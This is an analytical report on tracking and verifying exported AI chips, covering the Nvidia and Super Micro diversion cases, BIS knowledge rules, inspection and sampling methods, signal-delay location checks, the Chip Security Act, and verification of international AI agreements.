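Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025 without a formal order. Huang said he first heard of a US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, so Nvidia had some warning months earlier. A letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2024 would have required a license for sales to Megaspeed, whatever Nvidia believed about the customer. Officials may have hesitated to send one because it can alert a suspect. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, has asked the Commerce Department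 for a list of every such letter since January 2025, which should show how often BIS uses them.

### Users who never touch the chips

A complete, up-to-date location record can still leave out who uses a chip, because renting out a server doesn't move it. According to Hendrix's transcript, Scott told the hearing of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Lawmakers treat such remote use and buying chips through intermediaries as separate ways around the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

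A chip's user can change much faster than its owner. Nvidia has agreed to rent computing power from some of the cloud companies that buy its systems, under commitments worth $36 billion in July 2026. The cloud companies may stop serving Nvidia and sell the capacity to someone else who pays more. The user of thousands of chips could therefore change lawfully in a day without any new shipment record.

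A data center operator knows more about its customers than the chip supplier does, because it has to bill them. The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to ask about those customers before a sale. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could later check how much computing power each customer gets. They describe these audits as new to export enforcement and rate them as moderately effective.

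The audits would work less well if a customer resold its access. If a software company in Singapore rents 500 H100s and gives the password to a company in China, the operator's records will show only the Singapore company. Payment records and network traffic might reveal the arrangement, but a careful customer could disguise both. Better rules could therefore identify most direct customers, but no current method would reliably identify every final user.

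### What the law expects a seller to know

Suppliers also miss things because the law gives them only a limited duty to investigate. A company that ships without a license required for the destination breaks export rules even if it made an honest mistake. Other rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge", and these matter most after a resale.

Under the EAR, a company has knowledge of something if it is certain of it or is aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

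Exporters must ask questions when there are warning signs, which BIS calls "red flags". BIS's examples include a customer with little business background, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of work, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. If there are no red flags, an exporter can generally accept what the customer tells it, but Avellar and Grunewald explain that exporters must not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information.

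Suppose a distributor sells 100 servers to a reseller in Singapore:

- If the reseller says the servers are going to Shenzhen, the distributor knows of the planned diversion and must not go ahead.
- If the reseller asks for delivery to a freight forwarder and won't name the end user, the distributor has to investigate before shipping.
- If a sales manager tells staff not to ask for the end user's name because the answer might cost them the order, BIS could treat the distributor as having known.
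- If the reseller gives a believable false answer and nothing else looks wrong, the distributor generally isn't liable when the servers reach China.

The last case explains why much of the information is missing. A supplier that asks more than the usual questions may find a red flag, which it must then resolve or lose the sale. Asking only the usual questions is safer, provided nobody can prove that the supplier was avoiding the answer. At the hearing, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto asked whether Huang's ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". The difference could matter a great deal in court, because willful blindness, unlike incompetence alone, counts as evidence of knowledge. Nobody has charged Nvidia with either, and according to WKYU's unnamed source, the Justice Department doesn't view the company as a target.

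US officials say "the law follows the goods", so a Singapore company that resells Nvidia chips unlawfully can face the same penalties as an American one. BIS can fine a company on its own authority, but criminal cases require an arrest and often extradition. Avellar and Grunewald say that even following the paper trail may be impractical without the foreign government's help, because investigators need the company's records and perhaps access to its buildings.

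Congress or BIS could require suppliers to make certain checks whether or not they see a red flag. For example, a supplier might have to get proof of the end user, the site and its power supply for any order above $10 million. This would be fairer than making suppliers liable for everything a later buyer does, which would probably lead them to refuse small customers in much of Asia. The new license requirement for five countries already does part of this, because a seller there can no longer use ignorance of a customer's plans as a defense.

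### Should OBON's missing data center have alerted Nvidia?

The knowledge standard is hard to apply when a customer's plans are ambitious but possible. OBON, the suspected buyer in the Super Micro case, didn't have the 100 megawatts of data-center space its servers would need, according to officials Engadget cites. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation, so a new one of that size would have attracted attention.

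A salesperson could have come up with a similar figure from the size of the orders. OBON bought about $2.5 billion of servers. An eight-chip H100 server costs around $320,000 and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so

$2.5 billion ÷ $320,000 ≈ 7,800 servers

7,800 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 80 megawatts

Cooling and other equipment would bring the total close to 100 megawatts. The estimate is rough because some of the servers were newer models that cost more and use more power.

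Nvidia denies that this was a red flag. Its spokesperson called a startup's plan to grow in a friendly country an opportunity for America, and argued that servers help startups raise money and obtain data-center space. On this view, a company may sensibly buy servers before finding somewhere to put them. Huang also told senators that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months. OBON may have looked more credible than most startups because it had ties to Thailand's national AI project, according to the Bloomberg report relayed in MGR Online's *งานเข้า! สหรัฐฯ สงสัยว่าชิป Nvidia ถูกลักลอบส่งขาย 'จีน' ผ่านบริษัทใน 'ไทย'*.

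These are good reasons not to refuse a startup automatically, but they don't justify failing to ask where $2.5 billion of servers will go. Under BIS guidance from May 2025, it is a red flag for AI chip sales if a data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space. Much of OBON's buying came before this guidance, but the false leases that prosecutors describe suggest that the defendants expected someone to ask.

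Nvidia also pays close attention to data-center capacity when its own money is at stake. It tells investors that shortages of land, power and buildings could reduce its revenue, and it has guaranteed lease payments of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. It can't study every customer this closely, but OBON was spending enough to justify a few phone calls about its data-center capacity.

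If Nvidia knew how much OBON was buying, the officials are therefore right that the missing capacity called for an explanation. Super Micro had the more direct duty to ask because it made the sale. Asking might not have stopped the smuggling, since Nvidia too might have accepted false leases. A letter sent straight from the electricity company to BIS would be harder to fake. Thai officials could also have said how much power OBON's sites had, so asking them might have done more than sending the buyer another questionnaire.

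Former State Department official Daniel Remler says he never got a straight answer about how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia if they weren't serving customers in China. No single supplier could answer that fully, because each sees only its own sales. BIS could add up sales by country and compare each total with that country's data-center capacity.

### Salespeople who check their own customers

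GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell, often do the required checks on buyers themselves. A salesperson who finds a half-empty data center may lose a bonus and a good customer by reporting it, and will probably hear nothing more about the servers if they accept the buyer's explanation.

Refusing a suspicious customer hurts Nvidia less than it hurts the salesperson. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it faced supply constraints, so it could often sell that customer's chips to someone else. In the quarter to October, it earned $107.6 billion from data centers, 110 percent more than a year earlier. But a manager in Bangkok or Taipei can't count another region's sales toward a local target. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors accuse an Nvidia manager of hiding what was wrong with a sale. The case is an extreme example of what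 can happen when the same people make sales and inspect them.

It was also unclear which Nvidia executive was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had described the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible, but Teter told them he wasn't in charge of it, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, along with a board committee on national security and export controls, according to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). It had reportedly begun tightening its server checks before then, according to a July article, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026).

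These changes will help only if compliance staff can stop a sale and their pay doesn't depend on the sale going through. Senior people at Super Micro allegedly worked to undo compliance holds. BIS could make independent checks a condition of large licenses. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited auditors review whether exporters have checked their customers properly, though no accreditation system exists yet. BIS should choose the auditor for each review so the exporter can't pick a friendly one.

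### Why company reports are still worth having

Despite these weaknesses, suppliers have the best available records of what they made, which models they sold and who paid them. BIS would need years to rebuild that information from customs entries and would still lack many of the serial numbers. Nvidia's own site counts helped expose the gap at Megaspeed.

A duty to report also lets prosecutors charge a company that knowingly gives BIS false information, even if nobody can prove where the chips went. Taiwanese prosecutors used forgery charges in a similar way.

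Nvidia has given varying accounts of what it can track, which is a good reason to ask for its records. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Senator Warren confronted Huang with his past claims that Nvidia tracked every chip. He now says the supply chain is too complicated for that, and that no company can stop smuggling alone. His current position is much easier to believe. House Republicans also said that Huang couldn't recall or didn't know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks Nvidia had made. The company's sales system should contain such figures even if its chief executive doesn't remember them.

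### Huawei, Google and older chips

Even perfect reports from Nvidia and its resellers would leave out chips that these companies never handle. Huawei's are the hardest to count. Chinese foundries make chips for it, Chinese customers buy them, and BIS can't make any of these companies file reports. Foreign suppliers have records of some parts, such as the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, but these cover only what Huawei got from abroad. US intelligence agencies may know more than outside analysts. Without China's cooperation, public information would not be enough to produce a reliable count.

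Google's chips are much easier to track, even though most of them never go to an outside customer. Broadcom knows how many it has supplied and Google knows how many it has installed, so a government could require both figures and compare them. The government would need to impose a domestic reporting duty on the largest chip owners, which would also cover Amazon's and Microsoft's own chips.

New rules could account for only some older chips. If current owners had to declare their chips, honest companies would report theirs, but no new rule can reconstruct resales that left no record.

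The missing chips will matter less as they age. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so a registry that lost track of 1,000 of them would be missing about 315 H100-equivalents. If it lost track of 1,000 packages from GB200 systems, it would be missing about 2,500. A government with limited staff should therefore start with the newest chips, even though this would leave many A100s unaccounted for.

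## Checking the records against physical chips

A government can test a company's records by checking whether the chips are at their recorded locations. Avellar and Grunewald compare several checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. They rate a check "high" if most smugglers would find it hard to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated smuggler could evade it, and "low" if a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone. They consider smugglers ranging from small brokers to state-backed companies. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgment rather than experiments.

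| Check | Effectiveness | In use for exports or elsewhere | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Similar checks exist | Low |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes | High |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Similar checks exist | Moderate, during setup |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Similar checks exist | Moderate |
| Random return of chips | High | No | Moderate |
| Location by signal delay | High | No | Low |

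### Why document checks rate low

In a document check, an auditor picks a random sample of exported chips and follows each one through the paperwork. The auditor first compares the license with the purchase order, invoice, export filing and end-user statement to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations match. Next, the auditor compares those papers with the waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report, which should show that the goods went where the exporter declared. The result is a list of mismatches to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading if exporters uploaded their papers to a BIS website.

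The check rates low because the companies being examined supply the documents. A forger only has to make the invoice and the receiving report agree. A shell company can avoid forgery by signing genuine documents on behalf of a hidden buyer. The records may also end at the first resale abroad.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore see document checks mainly as a way to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. The goal is modest, but the checks are cheap and should catch careless sellers. They also help produce the list of chips that an inspector needs before visiting a site.

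### Visiting the data center

Before an inspection, the company sends its export license, end-use statement and delivery logs, along with a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. It also names the employees who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers of a random sample, and compare them with the company's inventory and with the numbers BIS holds. They photograph the equipment, recording the time and place in each image. Their report lists the chips they verified and any discrepancies, and BIS can consult it when the company next applies for a license.

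The staged inspection in the Super Micro case shows how physical checks can fail. Besides the replica servers, Avellar and Grunewald describe a defendant who allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. They want inspectors to check everyone's credentials against the names sent in advance, test whether the machines work, and look for signs that someone has moved a label.

Attestation, the cryptographic identity check built into advanced chips, would expose a replica with a perfect label, but it takes longer than reading the label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen the equipment and attestation to confirm the result.

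Inspectors also have to visit the place where the chips are. According to The Korea Times, US and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and questioned Alice Huang, a former executive, but Singapore didn't find enough evidence to charge her. Megaspeed's GPUs never entered Singapore, so inspectors couldn't have counted them there.

Avellar and Grunewald call site visits labor-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. They don't estimate the cost, and the best available figure is still CNAS's 2023 estimate of about $11 million a year for a full registry and inspection program.

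### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a share f of the chips on the list is missing, and the inspectors pick n chips from the list at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being a chip that is present, so the probability that all n are present is (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

Detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

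If 5 percent of the chips are missing, a sample of 59 gives

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95 percent

If only 1 percent are missing, the inspectors need 299 chips for the same result:

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 95 percent

As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the missing share gives the sample size needed for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. The total number of chips hardly matters, so a sample of 59 works about as well for a stock of 200,000 as for one of 2,000. In the earlier four-holder example, Buyer B should have had 3,200 chips and was missing 700, or 22 percent. A random sample of 13 would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

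At a site with 100,000 chips, even 1 percent is 1,000 chips. Inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 100 were missing.

The formula also assumes that the picks are independent. Smugglers usually take whole servers, so if one chip in a server is present, the other seven probably are too. Inspectors who check 59 chips should therefore take them from 59 different servers.

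The result does not hold if the company can influence which chips are checked. If a company should have 2,000 chips but has only 1,900, its staff could lead the inspectors to the full racks, and the inspectors could check all 1,900 without finding a problem. Giving the company the serial numbers in advance is nearly as bad, because it would have time to borrow machines or print labels. The inspectors should draw the sample themselves and reveal the numbers only once they are in the building.

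Replicas reduce the share of missing chips that inspectors can notice. If inspectors mistake nine out of ten replicas for real chips, a gap of 5 percent is as hard to detect as a gap of 0.5 percent would be without replicas. The chance of detecting it with a sample of 59 chips then falls from 95 percent to about 26 percent. If every replica passes inspection, a larger sample won't help.

It also matters who wrote the list. If Buyer B had supplied an inventory of only the 2,500 chips it still had, every chip in the sample would have been present. To detect the missing chips, the inspectors would have to sample from the distributor's record of 3,200 chips.

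### Inspecting by live video

Checking chips by video saves the cost of travel. In the first of two versions that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company installs fixed cameras, each with a digital certificate in its hardware that proves which camera sent the footage. Every camera should be in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. The IAEA uses fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq.

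In the second version, an employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor gives directions over an encrypted connection. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular server, show a serial number, or hold up a code the auditor has just made up, which makes it harder to pass off a recording as live video. Afterward, the auditor compares the racks and serial numbers in the video with the export documents and the inventory.

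Both versions use the same inputs and produce the same kind of report as a site visit, but they are easier to fool. AI software could replace the camera feed with a fake one during the session, and a genuine feed can show a replica. For fixed installations, Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to defeat both systems at once.

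Suitable cameras may also be hard to buy. The IAEA's models aren't sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found one commercial camera with the necessary certificates but couldn't confirm that it records time and location in the footage.

Cameras and inspectors can cover only known sites. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons program, partly because it focused on inspecting facilities. It later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. For chips, that information would include suppliers' sales records, which might list deliveries to undeclared sites.

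### Asking for chips back

A more unusual check is to make owners send their chips to inspectors. BIS or an auditor would draw serial numbers at random from a registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Owners would have to use an established shipping company such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to send chips from another country unnoticed. Staff would check each chip's identity and return the chip to its owner. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

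Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be a small burden, because data centers already swap out failed chips. They cite an annual replacement rate of about 0.45 percent at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. BIS could also lend owners chips from a reserve while theirs were away.

The burden depends on how many chips the owner has. An owner of 100,000 chips would hardly notice 59 extra removals. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45 percent, an owner of 2,000 chips replaces about nine a year, so a request for 59 would be more than six times as many as it normally removes in a year. BIS could reduce the burden by drawing one sample from all the chips in a country, but then it would learn less about any single company.

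Newer hardware may also make returns more awkward. Two chip packages share a board in a GB200 system, so the owner would probably have to send the whole board.

The short deadline works well against a smuggler who has already sold the chips, because a buyer in China is unlikely to give one back on request. But a smuggler who still controls the chips could have a courier bring one back in time, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. The smuggler might also send a replica, or another chip with the requested serial number on it. Embassy staff would therefore need training, equipment to test chips, and secure storage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

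### Measuring location by signal delay

A running chip can help prove its own location. The manufacturer first updates the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, and sets up "landmark" servers at known locations. BIS then asks the owner to start a check. A landmark sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

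Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. They have to go there and back, so

Maximum distance in kilometers = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. It may be much closer, because routers and indirect cables slow the signal down. The measurement therefore places the chip within a circle around the landmark rather than at an address, and readings from several landmarks can narrow the area. A computer inside the circle can't reply in place of a chip outside it, unless someone has extracted the chip's key.

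Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. If officials accept only replies within 10 milliseconds, the Shenzhen chip will always fail, but some chips that are where they should be may also fail because of slow connections. Raising the limit to 30 milliseconds to avoid false alarms could let a smuggler's chip in Shenzhen pass over a very direct private line. Avellar and Grunewald warn about such lines and recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries. Officials can set a stricter limit when a landmark is close by.

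A smuggler can also delay the replies by sending them on a detour. This makes the circle larger and the location less certain, but it can't make a distant chip look close. It would be more serious if a smuggler took control of a landmark, because they could then make up the reply times.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At its rate for the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data-center business takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

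### Chips that don't answer

Location checks work only on chips that have power and a network connection. Chips have neither while they are in boxes between the factory and the data center, which is when many of the known diversions took place. In the Super Micro case, for example, the servers allegedly went to China before Company-1 had installed them anywhere.

An accurate list of chips makes a failure to respond useful evidence. If a supplier reports delivering 576 chips to a data center in Johor on March 1, and only 500 have responded by May, someone should ask about the other 76. Without the supplier's report, officials would see 500 chips in Johor and have no reason to think any were missing.

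Chips may also fail to respond for legitimate reasons. Servers may wait weeks or months for power or cooling, and failed chips stop responding permanently. The list should therefore include an expected installation date for each delivery, along with any chips returned or scrapped. If that date passes and no chips from the delivery have responded, BIS could ask for a video walkthrough of the warehouse.

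Chips that predate the new firmware need an update before their location can be checked, and an owner with something to hide has no reason to install it. The checks also don't identify who is using a chip. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-center capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. A chip in one of those data centers could pass every location check while a Chinese company uses it.

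### Comparing purchases with power capacity

A site's electricity supply sets a limit on how many chips it can run. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. If a site can supply 5 megawatts to its servers, it can run about

5,000 ÷ 10.2 ≈ 490 servers, or 3,920 chips

If suppliers have delivered 10,000 H100s to that address, more than 6,000 of them must be in storage, switched off or somewhere else. Officials would need only the delivery records and the site's power contract, preferably from the electricity company. Avellar and Grunewald similarly point out that an inspector without exact records may still know roughly how many chips a company bought and notice that the building is too small for them.

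Electricity meters add information about what is running. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 possible technical controls, Ansari (2026) considers metering ready to use for a rough estimate. But a meter can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such estimates give false alarms.

High power use doesn't prove that the right chips are there either, because older servers could account for it. Small gaps are also hard to see. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, or 3 percent of the supply at a 5-megawatt site. The comparison works better for cases like OBON's, where a company buys far more equipment than its buildings could run.

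### Independent auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose letting BIS accredit private auditors to inspect sites, run video sessions and review how exporters check their customers. Auditors with local staff may know which business registries to trust, and a sales contract can give them access to buildings that US officials could enter only with the host government's consent.

Under the proposal, auditors would also submit their findings in a standard machine-readable format so that BIS's system could compare them with licenses and shipment records. If a company had bought 2,000 chips but no auditor had reviewed it, the system would flag the missing report. Otherwise, an exporter might avoid an audit by not disclosing that a customer had passed the purchase threshold.

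Auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient, even if BIS appoints them. BIS could reinspect a few sites and withdraw accreditation from any auditor who missed obvious gaps.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Warehouse workers, drivers, accountants, technicians and others may learn about a diversion before any inspector does. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a similar program at BIS.

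At those rates, a tip that led to a $50 million fine would earn the informant $5 million to $15 million, far more than a salesperson would lose by reporting a good customer. Rewards that large could also make smuggling more expensive, because everyone who relabeled a box could sell the information.

A front company may have no money left when BIS fines it, so a program that paid rewards only from collected fines would offer little for exposing one. Informants abroad could also lose their jobs or face lawsuits, and US law might not protect them. A tip is most useful when it includes serial numbers that BIS can compare with a supplier's records.

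### BIS's staff and budget

BIS needs staff to follow up on these checks. In 2025, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the roughly $191 million BIS received for 2025. Avellar and Grunewald say that even the full amount wouldn't give BIS enough resources for its work.

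BIS can't rely on site visits alone. As a rough estimate, if each visit takes two people a week, including travel and the report, the 33 staff in CNAS's plan could make about 740 visits in a 45-week working year, and only if they did nothing else. Thousands of companies hold AI chips, and some have many sites.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using the cheap checks to decide where to send inspectors. Signal delay would provide continuous monitoring, video would provide regular confirmation, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites and those where something looked wrong. This is sensible, but it depends on BIS acting promptly when a cheap check fails. If nobody investigated an alert for six months, a smuggler would have plenty of time to sell the rest of the chips.

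### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some of these checks mandatory. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main terms of that version:

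- The department would have one year after the law took effect to impose the requirement.
- The requirement would cover exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country.
- The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, as far as practicable.
- It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.

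Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

The choice of compliance method matters more than the deadline. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: site inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. If the Commerce Department accepted company statements, the law would add little to the documents that smugglers already falsify. MIT Technology Review reports that location signals are the hardest option to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that they are also the cheapest.

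Rehman rightly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or come at short notice. A company that knew the date could fill its empty racks for a day, which would make the sampling formula useless. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring unannounced visits in its own rules.

Under the committee's wording, the requirement applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so chips already in foreign data centers would fall outside it until someone moved or sold them. The law also wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would make advanced chips verify a license before they connect.

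By November 2026, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final package, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The sources said the act had changed little and expected the text within days. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the requirement should apply by December 2027.

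### Nvidia's objections to mandatory tracking

Nvidia has resisted hardware requirements partly on security grounds. In August 2025, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The company argued that hackers could exploit such features and said it doesn't install "secret tracking devices".

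The security argument is strong against a switch that can turn a chip off, because a hacker who gained control of the switch could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. It is weaker against a location check, because a chip can sign a message without giving the sender any control over it, and the owner can know about the check in advance. New firmware can still contain mistakes, so the system would need outside testing.

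The industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about the conversation. But the H100 prototype and Nvidia's development work support Foster's account.

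A third objection is commercial. Industry executives say mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups warn that Chinese competitors would gain, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Some buyers may well dislike a US agency knowing where their chips are. But while Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, losing a few would cost it little. The objection will be stronger if Chinese chips become a good substitute.

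### Nvidia's commitments of November 30, 2026

The day before Jensen Huang's first congressional interview, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and to apply the new US rules on remote access worldwide. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

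Nvidia had already introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a voluntary tool and marketed it as a way for customers to monitor the health of their GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. The tool shows only an approximate location, but that should be enough to tell whether a GPU is in Malaysia or China.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. By Huang's count, the company had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, so 100,000 is less than 1.5 percent of those sales. The new requirement should raise that share, because some neoclouds own tens of thousands of chips each.

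The effect on smuggling will depend on what Nvidia does when a customer's chips stop reporting. If it stops selling to that customer until an inspector has found the missing chips, the requirement could seriously deter smuggling. BIS would also need Nvidia's and the server builders' delivery lists, because a customer could install the software on 8,000 chips and leave out the 2,000 it had sold.

The requirement would probably have applied to Megaspeed and Aperia, which rented out computing power. It wouldn't have applied to Flying Tiger Tech, the server trader in the Taiwanese case, unless the trader's stated plan to run a data center had led Nvidia to classify it as a cloud provider. A smuggler can therefore avoid the software by posing as a manufacturer or a university that wants the chips for its own use.

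## Using supplier records to verify an agreement between states

A government that wants to hide chips can order companies and officials within its borders to falsify records, whereas a smuggler has to deceive the supplier, the customs service and any inspector who visits. The government can tell a foundry to report fewer wafers, a distributor to drop a customer from its books, and the electricity company to confirm the false figures. Requiring reports from both seller and buyer catches one dishonest company, but it doesn't help much when both companies answer to the government under suspicion.

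In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and possibly billions more on evading verification. They want verification to make cheating much harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long.

A government can't easily rewrite the records of companies in other countries. If a country legally imported 500,000 chips and declared 300,000, the foreign sellers and customs services would still have a record of the other 200,000. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using customs data this way, treating a surge in imports far beyond the needs of a country's declared data centers as a sign of a violation.

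The United States would learn more about China from supplier records than China would learn about the United States. Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro are American companies, so China would have to look elsewhere for independent evidence of what the US government had bought. The best sources would be TSMC in Taiwan and the memory makers in South Korea, but Chinese officials might not trust either. Taiwan's status is another problem. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

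Falsifying records on a national scale takes many people, any of whom might reveal it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers who reported concealed chips or false declarations, and offer them and their families asylum. Wasil and colleagues warn that a government could block employees from contacting inspectors, so they suggest regular in-person interviews.

### How the draft agreement would use sales records

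Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, propose two levels of checking. Each government first finds the chips in its own territory. Owners declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and officials compare the declarations with the full sales records of chip designers, server builders and distributors.

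Foreign inspectors would check whether the government has reported chip sales honestly. They would see only limited samples of the sales data, but would also interview people in the industry and visit sites. If a government had falsified 2 percent of its sales entries, a random sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry. The inspectors would still have to recognize it as false, probably by visiting the buyer. If the government had deleted sales from the data, no sample could include them.

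The plan starts with the largest clusters. Governments would find those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Finding clusters between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. The draft's legal text sets a stricter deadline of 120 days for every cluster above 16, but two years looks more realistic.

Inspectors would monitor the production of new chips, so they wouldn't have to rely on what a foundry reported. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

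If the figures didn't match, the country under suspicion would have five days to explain. The other side could then ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours, and there would be a limit of 20 such inspections per country each year. However, the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. Since its first members would be the United States and China, either could veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, but it would leave the discrepancy unresolved.

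### Ratings by cluster size

Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of the cluster it is supposed to find. In the table, "somewhat" means a method is useful but can't be relied on, and a dash means no rating.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain tracking, for international verification | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
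| Supply-chain tracking, for a government's own search | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections, for international verification | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft, for international verification | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring, for international verification | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |

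These ratings are the researchers' judgments. Nobody has tested them by hiding clusters of different sizes and checking how many an investigator could find from sales records.

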